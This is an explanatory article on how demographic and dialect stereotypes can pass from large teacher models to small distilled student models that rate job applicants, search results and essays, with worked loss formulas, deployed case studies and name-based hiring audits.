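# Stereotype transfer when distilling social judgments from a teacher model

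## How one model learns to judge people from another

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller, and engineers use distillation mostly to save money and time. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions or grade an essay, is expensive and slow to run, while a small student can often do one narrow job about as well. Some of these jobs involve judging people, such as deciding who suits a vacancy, how good an essay is, or what sort of person wrote a post. If the teacher marks down certain groups of people or ways of writing, the student may learn to do the same, possibly to a greater degree.

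*LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in use at the job site LinkedIn. Engineers gave a large commercial model (GPT-4o is the paper's example) a member's profile and a job description, and prompted it to identify the job's requirements, check the profile against them, and return a fit level with written reasons. Expert reviewers removed the poor answers. The engineers used the rest to train an in-house model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which then labeled a far larger collection of profiles and jobs. The process produced two small student models. One has 0.4 billion parameters and returns only the fit level (low, medium or high), which members see beside the job posting. The other writes an explanation if a member clicks for it, and gets about a thirtieth of the traffic. Most of the fit levels used to train the small classifier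 therefore came from the in-house model, which had itself learned from the commercial model.

### What the student copies

Suppose a teacher rates an applicant "high". That verdict is a hard label. To reach it, the teacher computed a probability for each possible verdict, say 67 percent high, 24 percent medium and 9 percent low, and this set of probabilities is a soft label. The teacher may also write out its reasons, known as a rationale. A student can learn from any of the three. The LinkedIn classifier learns from hard labels, and the LinkedIn explainer learns from rationales and from soft labels, which in its case are the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

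The choice between hard and soft labels affects how bias passes to the student. Suppose that changing the applicant's name lowers the teacher's probability for "high" from 67 to 60 percent. The hard label is still "high", so the student can learn about the 7-point drop from this applicant only if it is trained on soft labels. Hard labels can also transfer the bias, but only through applicants near a boundary, where the same small shift changes the label.

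Engineers often have only the teacher's generated text to train on, because closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't give outsiders access to their internals (*SODA*, 2026). Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues (2026) worked around this for a recruiting service in *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals*. They used GPT-5.2 mini to assign hard labels to 168,772 pairs of résumé and vacancy, trained a mid-sized open model on those labels, and then used the open model's probabilities as soft labels for a smaller student. Those probabilities come from the mid-sized model and may not match what GPT-5.2 mini computed internally.

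The standard way to train on soft labels comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$, a logit, for each possible verdict, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, logits of 3, 2 and 1 give the 67, 24 and 9 percent above. At $T=4$, they give 42, 33 and 25 percent. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order, so the probabilities the teacher assigns to less likely verdicts have more influence on training. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses $T=1$ afterwards.

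Training then consists of reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, the distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, P^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they diverge. The CE (cross-entropy) term penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the known correct label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Raising the temperature $T$ shrinks the corrections from the soft labels by a factor of about $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ restores them.

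Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight on the correct labels. Where nobody knows the correct label, the loss term for correct labels drops out, and the student learns only to imitate the teacher. Training then corrects each of the student's logits in proportion to $q_i - p_i$, the student's probability minus the teacher's. The correction is the same whether that difference reflects the applicant's skill or name.

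Soft labels also carry information about cases that the student is never trained on. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number that controlled how readily the student answered "3", the student recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. Recognizing digits is very different from judging job applicants, but the result is a reason to doubt that leaving a group out of the training cases would prevent the student from learning how the teacher judges that group.

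For generated text, the same loss applies at every word, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Engineers without access to the teacher's probabilities train the student to reproduce the teacher's text instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers a newer family of methods in which the student writes first and the teacher then gives guidance on that text.

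### Learning the reasons along with the verdict

Rationales became a common training material after Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, showed how much they could help a small model. Their illustration is a sum about carpet: a room is 11 feet by 15, its owner has 16 square feet of carpet, how much more does she need? A bare answer shows a student very little. A rationale that first states that area is length times width supplies the rule, which the student would otherwise have to work out from many examples. Their loss has two parts:

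$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The first part scores the student's label, and the second scores how well the student reproduces the teacher's rationale, with $\lambda$ setting how much the rationale counts. A tag at the start of the input determines which of the two the student produces. When the student is in use, the operator can request only the label, and the student then writes no rationale.

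ANLI is a hard test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. A student model with 220 million parameters scored 43.6 percent on it when trained only on human labels, and 49.6 percent when also trained on rationales from PaLM, a teacher model with 540 billion parameters. A student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80 percent of the data, outscored PaLM.

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) preferred a student that writes its rationale first and then bases its answer on it, because in the two-task design the rationale plays no direct part in the answer. In the two-task design, a stereotyped rationale from the teacher can affect the student's verdict only by changing the weights that both tasks share. A student that writes its rationale first can also produce a stereotyped rationale of its own and then base its verdict on it.

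Neither design guarantees a good rationale. Wang and colleagues checked 100 rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42 percent gave no information beyond the question and 37 percent did not justify the answer. They argue that a student trained on such rationales learns the mismatch between rationales and answers.

### Why people are harder to grade than sums

A social judgment is an assessment of something about a person, such as their competence, warmth, fit for a job or writing quality. A demographic stereotype, as used here, is a shift in such a judgment caused by a cue to the person's group when the relevant qualities are equal. For example, two applications for a bookkeeping job might list the same degree, employers and dates and differ only in the applicant's name, Claire Jensen or Latoya Jensen. If a model scores Claire's application 74 and Latoya's 68, the name caused the difference.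 Two texts that differ only in one cue form a matched pair.

A style stereotype is a change in how a model judges a person that is caused by wording when the content stays the same. "She is usually at the shop before anyone else" and "She be at the shop before anyone else" describe the same habit, but the second uses the grammar of African American English. If a model rates the employee as less competent when given the second sentence, the difference is due to dialect.

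Holding content equal takes more care with hedging than with dialect, since "I think sales rose" arguably claims less than "sales rose". Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built candidate profiles at set levels of competence, rendered each as several résumés with different wording and layout, and used an automatic check to discard any version whose evidence had changed. In tests of open language models under six conditions, screening decisions still changed with the presentation. Such changes show a stereotype only if they run consistently in one direction, rather than up as often as down. The group gap measures this as the average difference in a model's judgments between the two sides of many matched pairs, or between equally qualified groups.

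In arithmetic, checking the final answer is a simple defense against a bad teacher model. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) kept a piece of the teacher's reasoning only if its final answer matched the known one. In one of their datasets, 28 percent of the samples that passed still contained wrong reasoning, but the filter ensures that the student trains only on correct final answers.

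An applicant's promise has no correct answer to check a model's judgment against. Chekin and colleagues found that their student predicted seniority worst of all the dimensions, probably because recruiters disagree about who is "senior" and who is "mid-level". Personality is even harder to check. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LLM vs Small Model?*, used a language model's analyses of social media posts to train a small personality classifier, and they point out that nobody can observe a trait directly. In one of their examples, the large model assigned a writer one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types and gave a fluent paragraph for each of the four letters. Three of the letters disagreed with the writer's recorded type, which was itself based on self-report.

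Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied rating tasks that have several reasonable answers. Researchers usually check a judge model, a language model used to score texts, by measuring how often it agrees with one human label per item. For ratings of toxic comments, this check selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

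Builders of these systems therefore filter against whatever reference data they have. The essay-scoring student in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) learns from both the teacher's rationales and the scores that came with the essays, but those scores are themselves somebody's judgments. For résumés, *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses language models' judgments as ground truth because real hiring outcomes are often confidential. Real outcomes would not be a neutral standard either. Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026), in *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, used a language-model teacher to reduce the bias in their company's historical data.

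### Inheritance and amplification

A student model's bias may come from its teacher, from associations it learned in pretraining, or from unbalanced training cases. To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers need a control student, which is the same small pretrained model trained on the same cases but without the teacher's outputs, for instance on human labels.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, ran this three-way comparison on image classifiers. They trained a teacher to ignore changes of color, then trained students on images without recoloring. The teacher gave an image and its recolored copy the same label 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the control student and 82.1 percent for the distilled student. When they substituted a teacher without the color training, the distilled student's figure fell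 considerably, so its insensitivity to color had come from the color-trained teacher and not from distillation in general.

The researchers repeated the comparison with classifiers that guess gender from photographs of faces. The control student, trained only on a balanced set of photographs, was about equally accurate across races. The distilled student trained on the same photographs but also learned from a teacher that did poorly on one race. Its accuracy improved overall, but improved less on that race. This transfer of bias was weaker when the teacher and student had different architectures, and in one test it nearly disappeared.

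Inheritance means that the distilled student has a larger group gap than the control student, in the teacher's direction. Amplification means that the distilled student's gap is larger than the teacher's, in the same direction. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) gives evidence that amplification can happen. In many cases, students relied more than their teachers did on spurious cues, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but have no real bearing on it.

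Suppose that, on matched applications scored out of 100, the teacher scores one group 6 points below another, the control student scores it 2 points below, and the distilled student scores it 9 points below. The distilled student's gap is 7 points larger than the control's, which is inheritance, and 3 points larger than the teacher's, which is amplification.

If the student's gap were 5, the student would have inherited bias from the teacher without amplifying it. Distillation would account for 3 of the 5 points, since the control, a student of the same kind trained without the teacher, has a gap of 2. If the student's gap were 2, it would still treat the groups unequally, but to the same degree as the control, so distillation would have added nothing. Someone who measured only the teacher and the student would then probably report that a third of the bias had transferred.

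It is also possible for only the other condition to hold. If the teacher's gap is 6, the control's is 11 and the student's is 9, the student is more biased than its teacher but less biased than it would have been if trained on human labels. This is the outcome Jouanneau and colleagues might hope for from their teacher, or at least an improvement on the historical data. Measured gaps also carry sampling error, and two training runs of the same student can differ, so a difference of a point or two means little unless it recurs across runs.

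### From a biased teacher to an affected person

For a teacher's stereotypes to harm someone through a student, four things have to hold:

1. The teacher judges people differently by group or style when their relevant qualities are equal.
2. That difference is present in the outputs on which the student trains.
3. The student learns it from those outputs.
4. The student's judgments change what happens to people.

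Most available evidence addresses one of these at a time. An audit that feeds matched résumés to a large model can show that the teacher is biased under the auditor's prompt, but the outputs used to train the student may differ. LinkedIn's engineers split their prompt into smaller subtasks and had reviewers discard weak answers, which could remove some biased judgments or, if the reviewers shared the bias, let them through.

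The three-way comparison would test whether the student learns the difference, but nobody appears to have published one in which the student trains on a teacher's rationales about people. Hsieh and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their small models are subject to biases inherited from the teacher. This is reasonable to expect, but their experiments did not test it.

A score's effect on people depends on how it is used. An applicant who clears the bar by 20 points is unaffected by a 6-point gap, but one who would have cleared it by 3 now falls short. At LinkedIn, job seekers see the rating themselves, and the system steers members with a low fit toward other options. Someone wrongly rated "low" may never apply, so an auditor who counts rejections would miss them.

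## Distilled models that assess applicants and students

LinkedIn's fit ratings are one of several cases in which engineers have distilled a large language model's judgments into a small model. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator for LinkedIn's search engine. Chekin and colleagues match résumés to vacancies, and Jouanneau and colleagues rank freelancers for Malt, a European marketplace. In *CONFIT v3*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank résumés.

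Some of these student models serve real users, and others exist only in experiments. They also judge different things, such as a profile's relevance to the query "accountant, Utah" or a person's seniority or skill based on a résumé.

| System | What it rates | Teacher | Student (parameters) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn job fit, Fu and colleagues | A member against a job | A commercial model, then an in-house 7-billion model | 0.4 billion (rating), 1.5 billion (explanation) | In service |
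| LinkedIn search, Le and colleagues | A job posting or a member's profile against a query | GPT-o3 | 8 billion, then about 0.4 billion | In service |
| Résumé matching, Chekin and colleagues | A résumé against a vacancy | GPT-5.2 mini, then a 4-billion model | 0.6 billion | In service |
| Malt ranking, Jouanneau and colleagues | A freelancer against a project | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 million | Tested offline |
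| ConFit v3, Yu and colleagues | Twenty résumés against a job | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 and 32 billion | Research |

The papers on these systems are good evidence that distilled judgments reach people, and they measure how closely a student model copies its teacher. They contain very little about whether either model treats groups differently.

### Job fit and résumé matching

LinkedIn's job-fit rating and its explanation come from separate models, so the explanation may leave out a name or turn of phrase that affected the rating.

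Human reviewers checked some of the teachers' outputs for invented facts and unsupported reasons. Reviewers who read one profile at a time can catch claims that the profile doesn't support, but they can't see when an equally qualified person got a better rating.

LinkedIn keeps the rating model's absolute accuracy confidential. Fu and colleagues measured how much the wording of the student's explanations overlapped with the teacher's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored about 0.78. A 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 0.71 when it learned directly from the in-house teacher, and 0.77 when it learned from a 3-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from that teacher. In online use, the rate at which members applied for jobs rose by 0.24 percent, and qualified applications by 0.28 percent. None of these results are broken down by group, so the small average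 increases could hide a decrease for some groups.

The résumé-matching service typically finds about 150 candidates for a vacancy, and a recruiter reviews about 50 of them. The student grades each candidate on eight dimensions, including industry experience, skill proficiency and seniority. On vacancies held back from training, its labels matched those of GPT-5.2 mini 88.6 percent of the time.

The student model's agreement with recruiters appears even higher, at 888 of 927 recorded values (95.8 percent), but the recruiters saw the model's answers before recording their own, and they recorded values for only 120 of the 873 candidates they reviewed. Seniority accounted for 34 of the 39 disagreements. Chekin and colleagues call the result operational agreement rather than an independent check.

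GPT-5.2 mini also generated each label five times for 5,000 pairs of résumés and vacancies, to test whether its answers were consistent. Its first answer matched the majority in 94.8 to 99.7 percent of cases, depending on the dimension. The training labels for the two least stable dimensions came from a majority vote. Voting removes random errors from the labels, but it does not remove a stereotype that lowers the same candidates' scores every time.

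The researchers did not audit for bias. The platform's owner removes names, contact details and stated protected attributes before sharing the data with them, which should block any effect of a name. The data still contains the résumé's wording and indirect cues such as a college or club. The researchers warn that distillation may pass on bias from the labeling model, and they call for counterfactual tests and comparisons between groups.

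### LinkedIn's search evaluator

The search evaluator gives each result a grade from 0 to 4. LinkedIn's product team wrote a rubric and labeled a few hundred example results. GPT-o3 uses the rubric to grade a result on each attribute in the query, such as title, seniority or location, and a weighted rule combines these grades. Engineers then trained the 8-billion-parameter student on 312,000 of GPT-o3's outputs. The student grades tens of millions of results a day, at about one ninetieth of the teacher's cost.

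The evaluator grades postings in job search and members' profiles in people search, so it judges people only in the latter. One example query gives a man's name and "Utah". His profile puts him just over the border in Wyoming, working for a company in Utah, and GPT-o3 gives a 4 for the name and a 3 for the location. A stereotype could have little effect on those scores, but it could have more on the score for a query like "Who can help me with mortgage in the Bay Area", where the model has to decide from a profile whether someone could help.

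An even smaller student copies the evaluator's grades and ranks results live, for more than 10,000 requests a second. Engineers train it with rationales, but in use it outputs a single token, so nobody can read its reasons. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the live ranker has a second teacher, trained on members' past behavior. In people search, that behavior is lingering on someone's profile, or connecting with, following or messaging them. The ranker could therefore absorb members' biases as well as a language model's, and an audit of GPT-o3 would not detect the biases that came from members.

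LinkedIn measures agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of results that one rater graded $i$ and the other graded $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if they had graded independently. Kappa is 1 when the raters' grades are identical and 0 when their agreement is at chance level.

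| Linear kappa, from Le and colleagues | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert with human expert | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher with human experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student with human experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Student with teacher | not given | 0.81 |

Borisyuk and colleagues give 0.77 as the student's agreement with humans, but in the more detailed account that figure belongs to the teacher.

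The human labels are not a fully independent standard. Where GPT-o3 disagreed with a label, experts rechecked it and corrected it if they thought the model was right. In people search, this raised the teacher's agreement with the experts from 0.67 to 0.71. Many corrections were probably improvements, since the model often found evidence that a person had overlooked in a long profile. But experts rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake the model and the experts shared stayed in the labels. Neither LinkedIn paper on search reports testing outcomes by demographic group.

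### Résumé ranking and essay scoring in research

To train ConFit v3, Yu and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rank résumés for a job and kept only the answers that put the employer's accepted candidate at the top. They trained their student models on about 4,400 of these answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for moving the accepted candidate up the list. On a standard ranking measure with a maximum of 100, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 60.8, compared with 49.0 for the same model without this training and 57.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

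The filter brings past hiring decisions back into the training data. If an employer passed over a better-qualified woman, the filter discards the answers in which Claude ranked her first and keeps the ones that match the employer's decision.

A later step may have the opposite effect. Before the final training, the researchers dropped the cases that the student usually got wrong, because many of them contained candidates who looked stronger than the one accepted. Their explanation is that many strong candidates never applied. Discrimination would produce a similar pattern, and if it did so here, dropping these cases would remove some of its effect from the training data. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

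In RaDME, the essay scorer from *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, the large teacher model only writes reasons for the scores that human graders gave an essay's traits, such as organization or word choice. The student learns to produce a score and then the reasons. Since the training scores come from people, a teacher biased against a dialect can't lower them directly. It can still write harsher reasons, which may affect the student's scores because the student uses the same weights to produce both.

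### High agreement and unequal treatment

A student model that copies its teacher perfectly also reproduces the teacher's full gap between groups, so high agreement with the teacher can't show that the student model is fair.

A student model that copies its teacher imperfectly can also introduce a new gap between groups. Suppose a student model grades 1,000 profiles from 0 to 4, with all five grades equally common, and 100 of the profiles belong to one group. It matches the teacher exactly, except that it marks down 20 of those 100 people by one grade. The average disagreement is 0.02 of a grade, compared with 1.6 by chance, so kappa is about 0.99 even though one in five members of the group has lost a grade. In the same setting, a kappa of 0.81 would mean an average disagreement of about 0.3 of a grade, 15 times as much.

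Agreement with the teacher is still useful evidence about inheritance, because the more closely the student follows the teacher's scores, the harder it is for a large gap in those scores to disappear. Agreement with human experts is a better test of quality, but the experts may hold the same stereotype as the model. Only a comparison between groups, or between matched pairs, measures the gap. None of the systems in service described above has a published result of that kind. Malt has published two, one for its student and one for its teacher.

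### Malt's case for a language model as teacher

Malt is a site with more than 850,000 freelancers. Its record of who got which project doesn't reliably show who was suitable, because clients choose among the people the site shows them and favor those near the top. Jouanneau and colleagues add that past interactions can reinforce stereotypes and underrepresent some groups. They chose a language model as the teacher so that the scores would not depend on users' behavior.

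The prompt gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a project and twelve freelancer profiles, and asks for a short reason and a score for each. It fixes the meaning of six points on the scale, from 0 ("No relevant skills or experience") to 1 (a perfect match). The student copies only the scores. Its best-performing loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}\big[(s^t_f - s^s_f)^2\big] + \operatorname{mean}\big[\big((s^t_f - s^t_{f'}) - (s^s_f - s^s_{f'})\big)^2\big]$$

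Here $s^t_f$ and $s^s_f$ are the teacher's and the student's scores for freelancer $f$, and $f'$ is another freelancer considered for the same project. The first part penalizes wrong scores, and the second penalizes wrong differences between two freelancers' scores. Like the standard loss for soft labels, this loss treats a score difference caused by a cue to someone's group the same as one caused by skill.

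As a control, the researchers also trained the same student model on the historical labels. It recognized 98 percent of the freelancers marked as relevant in the historical data, but rejected only 6 percent of those marked as not relevant. The student trained on Gemini's scores recognized 91 percent and rejected 21 percent. The teacher therefore made the student more selective, but these figures don't show whether it also made the student fairer.

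The paper has one short test of this, which the researchers call preliminary. They split the test set by the gender that freelancers had declared and compared recall, the share of relevant freelancers whom the student rated as relevant. The difference between women and men was 0.005 with historical labels and 0.010 with Gemini's scores. Both figures appear to describe the same student measured against two standards, so they don't show what the teacher added.

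Recall against the teacher's own scores can't reveal the teacher's bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are equally suitable, and Gemini passes 90 of the men and 80 of the women. A student that copies Gemini exactly passes the same people, so its recall is 100 percent for both groups. Recall here counts only the people Gemini passed, so it leaves out the 20 women and 10 men Gemini failed.

The pass mark is also easy to reach. The best-performing student passed about 95 percent of the freelancers whom Gemini rated above 0.5, and about 73 percent of the rest. The system is meant to rank freelancers, and someone can drop several places while staying above the pass mark.

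### How the teacher weighs profiles on Malt

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) examined the teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, a study from the same company. They built 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers and 16 project briefs, varying each attribute independently. The model rated the chance of being hired from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 combinations, three times each. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man.

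On average, a woman's name changed the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2.

The averages hid some differences in how Gemini weighed the rest of the profile. An Arabic name lowered the score of an otherwise ideal candidate by 0.026 points and slightly increased the penalty for a weak reputation, but it reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071 points. Gemini penalized women more than men for charging less than the client offered, and less for lacking experience. Hoffmann and colleagues describe these as fundamentally different criteria for different groups. That seems strong for effects of a few hundredths of a point, when scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Still, effects that cancel out across all profiles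 change individual scores, and candidates with weak reputations scored somewhat lower if they had Arabic names.

Two further results are more worrying. When the researchers repeated the study with writers of search-optimized web content, a field in which most freelancers on the platform are women, profiles with women's names scored significantly lower on average. And when Gemini ranked three developers side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, names affected the results more. The prompt that produced the student's training scores contained twelve profiles at once, so the near-zero averages from one-at-a-time scoring may not apply to it. It was also about skill fit rather than the chance of being hired. Nobody has published a measurement of the group gap in the student's training scores.

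Malt's reason for using a language model is persuasive for bias that comes from the site itself. Gemini wasn't shown which freelancers the site had placed at the top, so its scores need not repeat that advantage. The argument is weaker for stereotypes, because Jouanneau and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can bring these from its own training. If the training profiles include ratings and badges, the teacher's scores also keep some of the site's old bias, since Gemini gives reputation heavy weight and freelancers earn a reputation by having been chosen before.

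### The Workday case and the EU AI Act

The best-known American case on automated screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal district court for Northern California. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success, and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

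In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, which would make a vendor responsible for its tools. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. These claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Because intent is not required, a vendor would gain little by showing that its student model learned the bias from another company's teacher.

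The European Union's AI Act lists employment and education among its high-risk uses. The employment category includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers access to self-employment, which matters for a freelance marketplace. The education category includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which may include essay scorers. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. For a distilled student model, the training data includes the teacher model's labels.

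These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems in the employment and education categories, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

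## Audits of hiring judgments by name and background

A student model can inherit a stereotype from its teacher only if the teacher has it. Most of the evidence on whether large language models stereotype job applicants comes from correspondence audits, which labor economists developed to study human employers. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the replies.

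In 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with applications under distinctively White or Black names. Applications with White names got about 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 2.1 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use both results as the human baseline for an audit of language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, though they give the second gap as 1.6 points.

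In such matched pairs, any consistent difference in the replies is due to the name. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a name can suggest social class as well as race. An audit of names also doesn't measure reactions to dialect, and it measures only how two names compare with each other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. One Gemini model scored both the men's and the women's versions of an underqualified résumé below the nameless version, and a Claude model scored both versions of a well-qualified résumé above it. Comparing only the men's and women's versions could miss both effects.

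### An audit of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level American job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant for a phone screen. To test for gender differences, they compared a man with a woman of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

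Most pairs got the same answer twice. The gap, in percentage points, comes from the rest:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{b - c}{N}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant got a "yes", $c$ is the number in which only the Black applicant did, and $N$ is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 2.12 points in favor of White names.

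| Model | Release | "Yes" answers (race audit) | Race gap (+ favors White names) | Gender gap (+ favors men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† |
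| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not given |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

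† The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, and Llama-3.3-70B to November 2024, a month too early.

The oldest model favored White names and men, and none of the thirteen newer models significantly favored either. Nine of them favored Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favored women.

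GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of applicants, rejecting about 10 percent of those with Black names and 8 percent of those with White names. This race gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among American employers, but the two are hard to compare. Employers call back far fewer applicants than the model approved, so a gap of that size makes a larger relative difference to an applicant's chances with employers.

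GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applicants in the race audit but 45 percent in the gender audit, although both audits used the same kind of applicants. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the model's figures deserve less weight.

### Earlier audits, and audits in Japan and India

Earlier audits often found the opposite. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested language models as search tools that match résumés to jobs and, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), found many of the same race and gender disparities as in older hiring software. That same year, Haozhe An and colleagues had models write emails telling applicants whether they got the job. The emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, though *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that the pattern depended on the prompt. In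 2025, a team led by Jiafu An found higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold about 11 percent of management posts in Japan. Claude had converted the résumés from American ones, so the careers in them weren't typically Japanese. This weakens any claim about Japanese applicants, but it can't explain the gap, because each résumé appeared under both men's and women's names.

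The researchers then told the models to disregard names and gender completely. The gap fell only to 0.137 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. So an engineer who adds such an instruction to a teacher's prompt can't assume the training labels will be neutral.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. Across four open models and résumés for 14 jobs, the surname had no significant effect on scores or shortlisting, though individual scores sometimes differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of an IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In another case, the name from the protected category scored higher, 78 against 55. The researchers chose these examples afterwards, so they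 are evidence of unstable scores more than of caste bias. In a parallel test with names common among American ethnic groups, Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences and the other three models showed none.

### Why the audits disagree

Newer models could behave differently from older ones. Within OpenAI's models, the race gap goes from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and about zero in 2026. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, a version of GPT-3.5, and found that it favored men. JobFair, a 2024 benchmark that Hoffstedde and colleagues summarize, instead found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. Age also isn't the only factor, since two Llama models released less than five months apart have race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16.

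So far, country explains little of the difference in audit results. Women's names had an advantage in Japan as well as in the American audits. The Indian result concerns caste and has no comparable American result.

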